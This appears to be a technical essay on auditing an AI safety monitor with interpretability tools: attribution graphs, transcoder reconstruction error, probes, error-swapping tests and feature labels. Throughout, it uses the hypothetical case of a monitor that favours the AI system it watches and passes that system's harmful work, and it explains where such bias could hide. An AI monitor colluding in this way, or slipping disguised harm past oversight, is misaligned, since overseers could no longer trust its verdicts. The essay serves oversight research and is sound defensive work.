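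On a prompt where the next word to predict was "telephone", the small model's graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders. With ordinary transcoders, which are trained separately for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores differ so much because cross-layer features shorten the paths. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary ones.

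Shorter paths may be less accurate. When the small model completed an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, the graph from ordinary transcoders contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at the first layer. If the original model does build up the concept in stages, the merged graph would still have the better replacement score, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that its causal structure would be wrong.

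Even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges, so analysts prune them before reading them. Pruned nodes then count as error. Ameisen and colleagues found that they could generally cut the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of completeness. On one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70 and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. Their paper also includes even smaller, simplified diagrams, which they chose not to score because such diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting parts. A reviewer who receives a diagram of a monitor's verdict with a dozen boxes should ask for its scores with everything outside the boxes counted as error.

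Birardi and Paulo (2026) report such figures in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* for a much-studied prompt, in which Gemma-2-2B has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A human analyst had put 21 features into five named groups. With only those features counted as explained, completeness was 0.70 and replacement was 0.30. Birardi and Paulo's automatic method put 458 features into eight groups and reached a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement of 0.53.

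The two sets of groups changed the model's answer almost equally often. The researchers took prompts about cities in the 49 other states, suppressed the features for the original place and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The answer changed to Austin for 40 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the human groups for the Dallas side, and none with random features. An explanation that leaves out 70% of the influence can therefore identify features that control an answer, but it is much weaker evidence that nothing else controls it.

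Error nodes dominate some graphs. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled letters and erratic capitals. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active just before its reply. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated those features. The text was unlike the transcoder's usual training data. Harmful work that reaches a monitor may also be disguised, and its graph could be just as hard to interpret.

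### Testing the graph against the monitor

Edge weights describe the local replacement model, which could reach the monitor's output in a different way than the monitor does. Analysts check this by changing a feature in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the downstream features changed. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the removed feature's influence on the downstream feature in the graph.

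The local replacement model matches the original less closely at layers further from a change. One layer after the change, its effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over later layers, the discrepancy in the effects' direction grew gradually, while the discrepancy in their size grew drastically. An edge from an early feature to the verdict score is therefore less trustworthy than one from a late feature, especially in its magnitude.

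Successful interventions can also seem like stronger evidence than they are. With attention frozen, a direct effect of one feature on another is nearly certain to appear because it follows from the fixed weights, so only the knock-on effects test the graph. Ameisen and colleagues tried their interventions at different layers and reported the layer with the largest effect, and they often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its original value to change the output. They suspect that the interventions capture the mechanisms only in part.

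The contributions in the table break down the monitor's score on one run. Removing the labelled features might not lower the score by 2.6, since later layers might compensate. An analyst should remove them, let the attention patterns change in response, and report the new score beside the one calculated by subtracting 2.6.

### Raising the score without explaining more

Zhuo and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which features a cross-layer transcoder activates. They trained a transcoder with each method on Qwen3-8B-Base and scored its graphs on the same 100 prompts.

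| Method | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The researchers' own method, Cross-Layer TopK, fixes the total number of active features per token, and how they are spread over the layers is learned in training. It did best on every measure of quality. JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but came second on both scores, which the researchers attribute to its larger number of active features. Having more features creates more paths that avoid error nodes, but it also means there are more features to interpret.

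Some layers are also reconstructed poorly, despite the completeness scores near 0.9. With the same number of features at every layer, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) exceeded 40% in layers 15 to 19, and Cross-Layer TopK lowered it there by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. These are middle layers, where one might expect to find the network's more abstract judgements about a text.

The extreme case is a graph with no dictionary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) builds attribution graphs directly from the neurons of the feed-forward blocks. If the analyst keeps every neuron, there is no reconstruction error and the replacement score is 1.0. This is still not a full explanation, because each token involves many thousands of neurons, and most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A replacement score is informative only when reported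 with the number of active features and evidence that people can interpret them.

With 10 to 100 active units per token, graphs made from the strongest neurons scored lower than those made from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders, but no lower than those made from another common type of transcoder. Neurons also have the advantage of being parts of the model, while it is less clear that features are. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random seed. In the largest pair, about 22,000 of the million features in one transcoder recurred in the other, and these accounted for 13.7% of all feature activity. About half of the recurring features closely matched a single neuron.

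They also compared how Gemma Scope transcoders and the original blocks respond to small changes in their input. The responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron-like features alone matched that figure, while the other features reached only about 0.05. These results are for ordinary transcoders, and the researchers describe their findings on cross-layer ones as preliminary. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about graph scores, because a feature node counts as explained even if it would vanish on retraining and matches little of what the monitor computes.

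### Sparse feature circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) takes a different approach, measuring what a set of features can do when everything else is neutralised. It finds sparse feature circuits, which are small sets of features and connections that account for a model's behaviour on a task. The method uses pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as sentences with a singular or a plural subject. For each node, including the error nodes, the analyst estimates how much the output would change if that node took its value from the other input. Nodes with a large enough effect form the circuit.

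The design suits a monitor because an analyst could pair two copies of the same harmful code, one attributed to the monitored system and the other to a stranger. The analyst could then look for favouritism in the nodes that account for the difference in the verdict score.

The standard quality measure is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) ÷ (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the output of interest, such as a verdict score. To compute m(circuit), the analyst sets every node outside the circuit to its average value; to compute m(empty), the analyst does this for every node. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, about 100 features accounted for most of the performance on subject–verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. The result depends partly on how the analyst estimates each node's effect. *RelP* (2025) repeated the evaluation with a different approximation and obtained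 more faithful circuits after removing the error nodes for attention and feed-forward blocks.

A later replication on Gemma-2-2B exposed a problem with averaging this measure. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.833 over some 50,000 sentences. But on many of these sentences the model barely preferred one verb form over the other, which made the denominator tiny and the ratio enormous. When the researchers kept only the 16,433 sentences on which the model was confident, the mean fell to 0.526. The values also formed two clusters, because the circuit worked well on about half the sentences and failed almost completely on the rest. The replication chose its nodes with an approximation that needs less computation than the original method, so it does not show that the original figures were too high. For a monitor, the result is a reason to ask for the full distribution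 of faithfulness values and to be wary of any ratio computed on verdict scores near zero.

The replication also measured an example of error acting through features. Setting most of the residual stream's error nodes at the last token to their averages left faithfulness at only 0.13. Restoring just 25 features in layer 18 or 19 to their original values raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of the error's effect probably ran through those features, although restoring them may also have made up for damage elsewhere.

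A highly faithful circuit can still omit some causes. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses cases in which either of two paths is enough to produce an output. A search that removes components one at a time can drop one of the paths without any loss of faithfulness, and fast linear approximations of such a search can miss both. Suppose a monitor would pass an item either because the code looks routine or because it recognises the author. A circuit with only the routine-code path would reproduce the verdict perfectly. Chen and colleagues recommend also running the test in reverse, by restoring components in a corrupted run, which recovers such alternatives.

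### The step that frozen attention hides

Attribution graphs show what information moves between tokens, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues found that this sometimes made their graphs essentially useless. They asked Haiku to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, and it chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)" and promotes the token "B". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that computation affected the answer by directing attention to option B. The researchers found by hand three features that fire on correct options and play a crucial role, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

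A monitor's task is much like this question. The instructions give two possible answers, the evidence is somewhere earlier in the text, and the monitor must combine them at the last token. It may do this by attending to whichever answer or part of the item its earlier layers have marked. A graph could then show that reassuring comments in a program led to a pass without showing why the monitor attended to those comments rather than to the line that leaks a password.

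Neither graph score would reveal this gap, because frozen attention patterns are neither features nor error nodes and so are left out of the calculation. A graph that misses the deciding step can still have a completeness score of 0.9. The published scores also come from prompts on which the gap is likely to be small. Zhuo and colleagues excluded any prompt in which the correct next token had already appeared, and Shabalin and Piotrowski used a similar rule. If a monitor's instructions contain the words "flag" and "pass", as they normally would, this rule would exclude every verdict it gives.

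Standard graphs also omit inactive features, including those that other features have suppressed. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and it answers questions about famous people partly because other features suppress those features. A monitor could pass harmful work in the same way, by suppressing a feature for harm that would normally lead to a flag. Ameisen and colleagues looked for suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts and examining any feature active on at least one prompt in the pair. An analyst could do the same with a harmful item that the monitor passed and a similar one that it flagged.

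Researchers have begun to trace attention as well. Before a final rescaling, the strength with which one token attends to another is a product of the two tokens' activations and a fixed matrix. If each activation is a sum of features plus an error, the product expands into a term for every pair of features, one from each token, plus terms that involve the errors. With 100 active features per token, there are 10,000 feature pairs for one attention head and one pair of tokens. The explanation must still include the reconstruction errors, which now also affect how strongly the monitor attends to each token.

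Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through such pairs and add the results to attribution graphs. Other researchers reduce the number of terms by looking for a few directions that matter to each head. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals that the model writes at one token and that cause a head to attend to it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds interpretable components of this kind in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct, and measures how much each adds to the attention score. Some of these components link items mentioned together in a text, one of the mechanisms Ameisen and colleagues suspected behind the multiple-choice answer.

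Another option is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that removes most attention connections. Across ten pruned attribution graphs, 90% of the attention's contribution came from 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary GPT-2. A developer could retrain a monitor this way, but the explanation would apply only to the retrained version, which the developer would then have to deploy.

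## Finding out what the reconstruction error contains

An error node in an attribution graph shows how much the reconstruction error contributed to a verdict, but not what the error represents. Several studies have found that much of the error follows simple patterns, and that in some cases it contains information about harm or deception. If it were random noise, it would have no connection to the item's author or content, and a reviewer could worry about it much less.

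### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues measured how well a linear formula can predict the reconstruction error from the original activation. They studied public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text because dictionaries reconstruct early tokens unusually well.

They began with the squared length of the error vector, which measures how badly the dictionary reconstructed a given token. A linear formula explained 70% to 95% of its variance, and often more than 90%. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the activation's length, did much worse except in the first few layers. The error vector itself was harder to predict. The formula explained 15% to 72% of its variance, depending on the dictionary, and typically about half.

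Some dictionaries consistently produce reconstructions that are too small, which would make the error easy to predict. If this shrinkage were the full explanation, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The measured similarity was about 0.5, so shrinkage explains only part of the result.

Engels and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of Gemma 2 9B. They predicted a larger dictionary's error on each token well by multiplying a small dictionary's error on that token by a constant. An analyst can therefore use a small dictionary, which takes less compute, to find the items that a larger one would also reconstruct badly.

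### Linear and nonlinear error

The linear formula divides the error into two parts:

linear error = the part that the formula predicts from the activation

nonlinear error = reconstruction error − linear error

If a dictionary has an FVU of 20% and the formula predicts half of the error's variance, the nonlinear error amounts to 10% of the variance in the activations. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear error's share of the variance stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, if the number of active features per token was held fixed. Nearly all the improvement from a larger dictionary came from lower linear error. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell slightly.

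To explain this, Engels and colleagues proposed that the error has three sources. The model may have features that the dictionary has not learned. Its activations may also have a dense component, which no sparse sum of features can represent. Finally, the dictionary makes mistakes, such as activating a feature too strongly. They suggest that linear error comes mostly from unlearned features and the dense component, and nonlinear error mostly from the dictionary's mistakes.

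The evidence that linear and nonlinear error are different kinds of error is suggestive. A new dictionary trained on the linear error left 54% of its variance unexplained, and one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. The features learned from linear error were also about five percentage points more interpretable. These differences are small for two supposedly different kinds of error. In a simulation that added known amounts of noise to artificial activations, the method estimated the amounts well when the activations were built from real dictionary features, but failed when they were built from random directions.

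A large linear error suggests that a bigger or better-targeted dictionary could explain more of the monitor. If the error is mostly nonlinear, adding features will probably not help much. Nonlinear error still affects the model. When Engels and colleagues ran a splice test, restoring either part of the error reduced the damage to the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

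The dictionary's mistakes can also make an attribution graph misleading. Suppose a feature for stolen credentials should add 1.0 to the verdict score, but the dictionary activates it too strongly and its contribution in the graph is 1.5. The error node must contribute −0.5 to make the total correct. If the monitor passed the item, that −0.5 would look like a hidden reason to pass it, although it only corrects the dictionary's overestimate. The analyst can check for such corrections by measuring how much of the error lies along the directions of the active features.

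Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the error. A slower, more thorough method of choosing the active features lowered total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. They also used the reconstructions of earlier parts of the network to predict the error, and these predictions accounted for up to about 10% of it. An analyst could use such predictions to trace a small part of an error node's contribution back to earlier features.

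### Why rare concepts go missing

A dictionary has a limited number of features, and training favours those that reduce the error most often. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied which concepts get their own feature. They trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept's name and took the five most active features at the last token. A language model described these features, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but they found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

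They then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often its name occurred in text like the dictionary's training data. The chance rose with frequency along an S-shaped curve and passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of live features, meaning those that activate at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Only about 12 million of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary were live.

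The table applies this rule to a monitor whose items are 2,000 tokens long, for a concept that takes up one token in each item where it appears.

| Live features | Frequency needed for an even chance | Equivalent in items |
|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 1 in 65,000 tokens | 1 in 33 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million tokens | 1 in 500 |
| 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens | 1 in 6,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million tokens | 1 in 50,000 |

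A concept that appears in one of every 50,000 items would therefore probably have no feature of its own in any of the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained. If the item repeated the concept 20 times, the concept's frequency would rise to 1 in 5 million tokens, which is high enough that it could have its own feature in the largest dictionary but not in the other two.

These figures are only a rough guide, because the rule comes from single-word concepts in one model and from an early dictionary design. Templeton and colleagues also could not tell whether the rule depends on a concept's frequency in the dictionary's training text or in the model's, because the two were very similar. For a monitor, they may be very different. A dictionary trained on web pages may have no feature for the internal name of the system being watched, even if that name appears in every item the monitor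 reads.

A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction, represented by a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A concept missing from a list of features is therefore not necessarily in the error.

Common concepts can go missing too. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared the features active on a noun in a short prompt with those active on the same noun in a longer phrase. Some features disappeared in the longer phrase, though a substantial share of these were detectable at earlier layers. So even if a dictionary contains the right feature, that feature may not activate on a complicated item.

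### Dictionaries trained on a narrow domain

If a dictionary misses the concepts a monitor uses because they are rare in general text, training it on text like the monitor's inputs should help. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested this on medical text in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They trained dictionaries for layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens) and compared them with Google's general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries.

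The medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variance, and they preserved more of the model's predictions in splice tests. Their features included ones for infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur. The Gemma Scope features that the researchers listed for comparison included ones for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". Some of the improvement may come from the text's format, since about 183,000 of the examples came from one collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

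The remaining error was smaller but less linear. O'Neill and colleagues also report that nonlinear error accounted for more of the variance in the activations than it did with Gemma Scope. Narrow training therefore seems to have removed only linear error. They conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires, but the remaining nonlinear error makes this doubtful.

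An analyst can also keep a general dictionary and train a small second one to predict its error. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) added 1,024 features this way in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. About five were active on each token, and they were trained on a billion tokens from each domain. The table gives the share of variance explained in Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Text | General dictionary | With second dictionary |
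|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| United Nations debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |

Results on general text changed by less than 1%. Retraining the whole dictionary on the United Nations debates raised the share for those debates to 85.0% but reduced it for general text from 71.9% to 51.5%. That loss might be acceptable for a monitor that reads only one kind of text.

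Both approaches leave much unexplained, and either can miss rare items in the domain. A dictionary trained on a monitor's ordinary traffic will learn what is common in that traffic. If harmful work is one item in 50,000, the analyst has to add many more examples of it to the training data.

### Information about harm in the error

A probe can show whether the activations contain a particular kind of information and whether the reconstruction preserves it. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random positive example, such as a harmful request, than to a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

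In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They tested the probes on requests similar to the training data and on a harder set with different sources and unfamiliar jailbreaks (phrasings designed to get around a model's safeguards). A probe on the original activations scored above 0.999 on the harder set. A probe on the dictionary's reconstructions scored 0.0018 lower than the original probe on the familiar requests and 0.048 lower on the harder set. Training the dictionary further on chat data reduced the gap on the harder set to 0.039.

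The reconstruction therefore lost information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar requests. A reviewer who saw only the results on familiar requests would have concluded that the dictionary kept almost everything relevant to harm. Smith and colleagues did not train a probe on the error itself.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison across 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Probes on dictionary features beat probes on the original activations in only 2.2% of the tasks. This is weaker evidence about the error because each feature-based probe used at most 128 features, so the missing information could have been in the error or spread over the thousands of features that the probe ignored.

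*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measures the error's share directly. It examines a published probe that detects deception from the activations at layer 20 of Qwen3-8B. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a fixed set of weights, so its score divides exactly, apart from a constant:

probe score = score from the reconstruction + score from the error

The error contributed 74% of the probe's margin between the two classes, and the reconstruction contributed only 26%. Removing the 50 most relevant features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions when it read the reconstruction, but only 2.1% when it read the original activations. An analyst who experimented only on reconstructions would have greatly overestimated how much those features mattered.

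*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) provides similar evidence from a different kind of detector, applying a dictionary to a system that looks for abnormal images. Leaving out the reconstruction error lowered the system's average AUROC from 0.872 to 0.837 across 40 image categories. The researchers trained the dictionary only on a calibration set, much as an analyst might train one on a monitor's routine traffic.

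These results show that the error can contain information about harm, deception or abnormality, but they do not show that a monitor would use it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also draws this distinction.

### Probing the error for authorship and harm

A reviewer can ask the analyst for three tests of a monitor's reconstruction error. The simplest uses two probes, one trained to predict who wrote an item and the other to predict whether it is harmful. The analyst trains each probe three times, on the original activations, on the reconstructions and on the error.

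The test items need to include harmful and harmless work from both the monitored system and other authors. Otherwise a probe for harm may learn to recognise the author, or a probe for authorship may learn to recognise harm. A probe may also learn a trivial difference between the classes. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, which was to distinguish human text from ChatGPT's, a single feature that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop. Smith and colleagues found that only their harmless examples contained questions, and had to remove such differences before training their probes.

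The analyst should test for authorship with two sets of items. The first set repeats the same text and changes only the stated author, to test whether the error contains information about the stated author. The second set uses text from the monitored system and other authors doing the same tasks, with nothing in the text naming them, to test whether the error contains signs of the author's style.

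A probe can succeed on the error even when the dictionary has captured the concept. Suppose the dictionary has a good feature for harm but activates it at 90% of the correct strength. The remaining 10% is in the error, and a probe may detect it as easily as the full signal, because large weights can compensate for a small signal. The analyst should also report how much of the score of the probe on the original activations comes from the reconstruction and how much from the error, as in the Qwen example. A large share from the error would be a much better reason for concern than a successful probe on the error alone.

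If the probe on the error fails to detect a property, the first thing to check is whether the probe on the original activations detects it. If that probe also fails, the test may have had too little data, or a linear probe may be unable to detect the property. If it succeeds, the failure on the error is reasonable evidence that the error has no simple linear signal for that property at that layer and token.

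A null result from the probe is only limited evidence that the information is absent. With 100 positive and 100 negative test items, an AUROC of 0.50 is compatible with a true value of up to about 0.58. The information may also be at another token. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts at the last token was almost at right angles to the one found by taking maximum values over all tokens, and that removing the first direction left the second essentially intact. A probe also tests only for properties the analyst has labelled, so a null result for authorship does not rule out a signal such as a code word.

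### Training a second dictionary on the error

A second dictionary can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. The analyst trains it to predict the first dictionary's error on the monitor's items, as Koriagin and colleagues did, then describes the new features and checks which are more active on harmful items that the monitor passed. The analyst can then train a third dictionary on the remaining error, and so on, a method that *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls boosting.

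The reviewer should ask how much of the error the second dictionary explains on held-out items. If the first dictionary has an FVU of 20% and the second leaves 55% of that error unexplained, then 11% of the original variance is still unexplained, and finding no suspicious features would give the reviewer no information about it. The 55% is about what Engels and colleagues found for the two parts of the error.

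If the second dictionary explains most of the error and none of its features relates to authorship or concealment, the error probably contains no common, sparse feature for either. The dictionary could still have missed a rare one. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, 1,024 new features would have an even chance of including one for a concept that occurs about once in a thousand tokens, and a lower chance for rarer concepts. The analyst can raise these chances by adding many matched harmful items to the training data.

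A dictionary can also reconstruct well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports an experiment on artificial data with known features, in which three of four dictionary designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that each design assumes concepts are arranged in a particular way and systematically misses concepts arranged differently. A second dictionary of the same design may therefore miss the same concepts, so the analyst should use a different design for at least one attempt.

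### Swapping the error between matched inputs

Probes and a second dictionary cannot show whether the error changes the monitor's verdict. To test this, the analyst can swap the errors of two matched inputs. Version A is a harmful item attributed to the monitored system, and version B is the same item attributed to a stranger. The two versions must have the same number of tokens so that each error vector has a counterpart.

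The analyst runs the monitor on both versions and splits the activations at one layer into reconstruction and error. Next, the analyst combines the reconstruction from A with the error from B at every token, runs the remaining layers and records the verdict score, then does the same with the reconstruction from B and the error from A. The results might look like this:

| | Error from A | Error from B |
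|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from A | −1.2 (pass) | +0.6 (flag) |
| Reconstruction from B | −0.8 (pass) | +1.0 (flag) |

The top-left and bottom-right scores are from the ordinary runs. The monitor passed the item when it came from the monitored system and flagged it when it came from a stranger, and the two scores differ by 2.2. Changing the error accounts for 1.8 of that difference and changing the reconstruction for 0.4. In this example the favouritism acts mainly through the error, so an explanation based on the features at this layer would miss most of it.

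The test includes every kind of error, linear or not, and requires no labels. The method for finding sparse feature circuits also estimates the effects of error nodes from paired inputs, but it uses an approximation, whereas a swap runs the monitor's later layers on the changed activations.

Some verdicts may flip for reasons unrelated to authorship. The error from A corrects mistakes in the reconstruction from A, but the error from B may not, so combining B's error with A's reconstruction may give an activation unlike anything the monitor normally produces. To measure this effect, the analyst should also swap errors between versions attributed to two different strangers. If 4% of verdicts flip in that comparison and 5% flip when one author is the monitored system, the difference could be chance. If 30% flip when one author is the monitored system, the error very likely carries information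 about the author that affects the verdict.

The analyst should swap the errors in both directions, for the same reason that Chen and colleagues recommend testing circuits in reverse. If the reconstruction and the error are each enough on their own to identify the favoured author, putting the stranger's error into version A would change nothing, but putting A's error into version B would turn the flag into a pass.

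When no verdict flips in either direction and the scores barely move, the error at that layer has little effect on how the monitor treats the two versions. If the monitor still treats them differently, the cause is in the features. If it treats both the same, there was no favouritism for the test to locate. With no flips in 300 pairs, the true flip rate for similar pairs is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

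Such a result applies only to what differs between the paired versions, so it would not reveal a signal that appears in both or in neither. Information carried by features at one layer may also be in the error at another. The analyst should therefore repeat the swap at each layer the explanation uses, with pairs that differ in the author's style as well as the stated name. Pairs that differ in style are harder to match because two authors rarely write programs with the same number of tokens. One option is to swap only the error at the last token before the verdict, but this misses any effect that reaches the verdict through attention to earlier tokens.

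## Accounting for features without a reliable label

Even a dictionary that reconstructed a monitor's activations perfectly wouldn't explain the verdicts if nobody knew what its features represented. Dictionaries have too many features for people to describe by hand, so analysts use language models to write the descriptions, called labels. Many labels are wrong or incomplete, and an attribution graph looks as convincing with bad labels as with good ones. A reviewer needs to know how the analyst tested the labels and how much of the verdict score comes from features whose labels passed.

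### How analysts make and score labels

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature activated. They showed a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 short passages per feature with the activating tokens marked, and asked it to describe the feature briefly. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

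The choice of passages affects the label. When the second model saw only passages with the strongest activations, its labels were often precise but too narrow. When it saw passages from the whole range of strengths, some labels became too broad to mean much. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) points out that such choices also influence the scores that labels receive.

Nobody has a list of correct labels to check against, so analysts test how well a label predicts the feature's behaviour. There are several ways to do this:

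- Simulation. A model reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature will activate on each token. The score is the correlation with the real activations.
- Detection. A model uses the label to pick out the passages that activate the feature from a mixed set.
- Fuzzing. A model judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.
- Intervention. The analyst changes the feature's activation while the model writes, and measures whether the label fits the resulting change in the text.

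*DECODE* (2026) notes that the same label can do well on one of these scores and poorly on another. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that makes the model write words about reputation. Its effect is easy to describe, but its detection score was only 0.6 because no simple property of the input predicts when it activates.

A high score can also overstate how well a label fits its feature. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) tests each label on four passages that activate the feature and ten random ones, so a judge that always answered "no" would usually score 71%. Or suppose a rare feature activates in one passage out of 10,000, and its label fits that passage but also 5% of the others. On a test set with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the label would score 97.5%. In ordinary text, it would fit about 500 inactive passages for every active one.

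Good scores also don't show that the model has learned anything. Birardi and Paulo cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that label scores can be similar for a trained model and one with random weights. This is the main reason to include a causal test, such as the one in which Birardi and Paulo swapped the features for one place with those for another. The swap changed the model's answer to the intended capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of US states, compared with 0.7% when they changed random features from the same layers. On a task about painters' first names, the figures were only 18.9% and 1.1%.

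### Features that miss similar text

The passages that activate a feature don't show which similar passages fail to activate it. To measure how often a feature misses such passages, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 activating examples of the feature, without a label, and had it write ten similar texts. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activate it.

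They applied the test to a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. The quality of the new texts does not explain these failures. When people compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples, they rated 79% indistinguishable, compared with 83% for real examples.

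Only 6% of the well-labelled features did this badly, but the share may be higher among the features that matter for a monitor. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens, and any that often failed to activate on shortened passages. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. A feature for an unusual kind of sabotage, or one that depends on a long stretch of code, would probably have been excluded.

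Ten texts per feature are enough to estimate averages over a dictionary but too few to approve one important label. If a feature activates on nine of ten texts, its true sensitivity could be as low as 56% (the bottom of a 95% confidence interval).

### Wrong labels and attempts to improve them

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the results that Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude 3 Sonnet. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of dictionaries with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and they reproduced the basic results. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

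Other labels failed simple checks. One feature labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed this feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as exposure to hazards also activated on exposure in photography, and one labelled as climate change was active on 97% of tokens. Five features in one layer had different labels about coffee, but the researchers could not tell them apart by testing words chosen to suit each label.

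Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the study gives no error rate. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to rely on the method for safety. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports similar cases. In one, texts written to match a feature's public label about web development did not activate the feature, which responded to the programming language Dart.

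Repeated testing can catch some of these mistakes. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an AI agent that tests a feature's label by writing 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. The agent runs the texts through the model and revises the label where it fails. It ranks the candidate labels by seven measures, including detection and fuzzing. One feature's original label was about expressing knowledge of technology, but the agent found that the feature responded to informal French. For another feature, the agent could not choose between code with equations and medical research, so it reported both.

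A revised label ranked first for 64% of features when the agent used GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates are weaker evidence than they look, and less persuasive than the individual corrections, because each original label was ranked against up to four revisions. With four revisions, a revision would rank first 80% of the time even if all five labels were equally good.

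### Splitting, absorption and gaps in a harm label

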